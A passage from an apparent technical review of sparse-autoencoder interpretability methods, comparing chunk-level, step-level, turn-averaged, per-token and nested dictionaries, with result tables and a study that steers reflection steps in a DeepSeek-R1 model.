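| Correct, school maths (accuracy, %) | 70.5 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 78.6 | 80.6 |
| Correct, harder maths (accuracy, %) | 70.7 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 |
| Follows logically, harder maths (accuracy, %) | 55.1 | 60.6 | 67.4 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| Length, school maths (error) | 28.0 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| First token, school maths (perplexity) | 61.0 | 103.5 | 61.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

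The largest gains by far are for length and first token, which are surface properties. We would expect this because the code has to reproduce the exact words of a step. Mean-Chunk also keeps wording because it rebuilds its own input. The gains on correctness are small, and a token SAE does best on the harder problems. The codes are not very sparse, with 16–29% of their entries active on average. The encoder starts as a copy of a language model and then trains further, so its features describe that retrained copy more than the original model.

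Yang and colleagues decoded each code in the context of a different problem to check that the codes hold only new information. Judge models scored how independent the resulting text was of the original problem, and the average scores were at least 4.91 out of 5. But a code that held no information would also score 5, so the test needs a second score for how much of the original step the text preserves.

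In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) represented each reasoning step by a single activation, taken at the line break that separates it from the next step. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, used GPT-5 to label steps as reflection, backtracking or other, and combined the features specific to reflection into one direction. On a maths competition, weakening that direction reduced the number of reflection steps from 90.5 to as few as 58.6, and strengthening it raised the number to as many as 166.9.

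The direction clearly affects the model, but it may do so by making a particular word more likely. At a line break, the model predicts the first token of the next step, and reflection steps in this model often start with "Wait". A feature that raises the probability of "Wait" would produce more reflection without representing reflection. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their features with those of an ordinary SAE, so it is unclear how much the choice of unit contributed.

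### What averaging loses

A chunk-level feature has one strength for the whole chunk. If a plant biology feature is active in a 512-token chunk, a reader can't tell from that number whether the subject comes up in the first sentence or the last. A brief mention may not show up at all. An asthma feature that fires with strength 10 on only one token of a 128-token passage has an average strength of 0.08, too low to stand out among features that are active throughout.

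Models also don't spread information evenly over a text. The turn-averaging study cites earlier findings that the activation at a full stop summarises the sentence before it, and that information about a long name collects at its last token. An average weights these tokens the same as all the others.

The same study measured how badly a dictionary trained on averages fits single tokens. It divided the squared error by the average squared length of the activations, so an SAE that always returned zero would score 1.

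| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Separate SAEs for average and remainder | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged SAE reconstructs single-token activations less accurately than an output of all zeros would. Researchers therefore can't substitute its output for the model's activations while the model processes a text, which they need to do to trace a computation from token to token. Turn-averaging also loses detail. A judge matching feature descriptions to one of ten texts was right 95.0% of the time with per-token features, using each feature's highest activation, and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features.

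In return, turn-averaged features allow much smaller attribution graphs, which show how features in earlier layers influence later features and the model's output. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, the researchers estimate about 5,000 possible nodes across four layers, compared with 128,000 for per-token features. But the smaller graph's links predicted the effects of interventions less well, and its features accounted for less of the model's computation.

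The nested SAE in the table avoids most of this loss. Half of its dictionary has to reconstruct the turn's average, and the whole dictionary has to reconstruct each token. Its error on single tokens is almost as low as the per-token SAE's, and its features accounted for more of the computation than those of either alternative. It resembles a T-SAE whose high-level part must match the average of a long span instead of staying similar from one token to the next. In the coverage test, however, its features won at most 31.5% of their comparisons. The researchers labelled these features from individual tokens, as they did the per-token features, and this may have hidden some of what the nested SAE's features represent.
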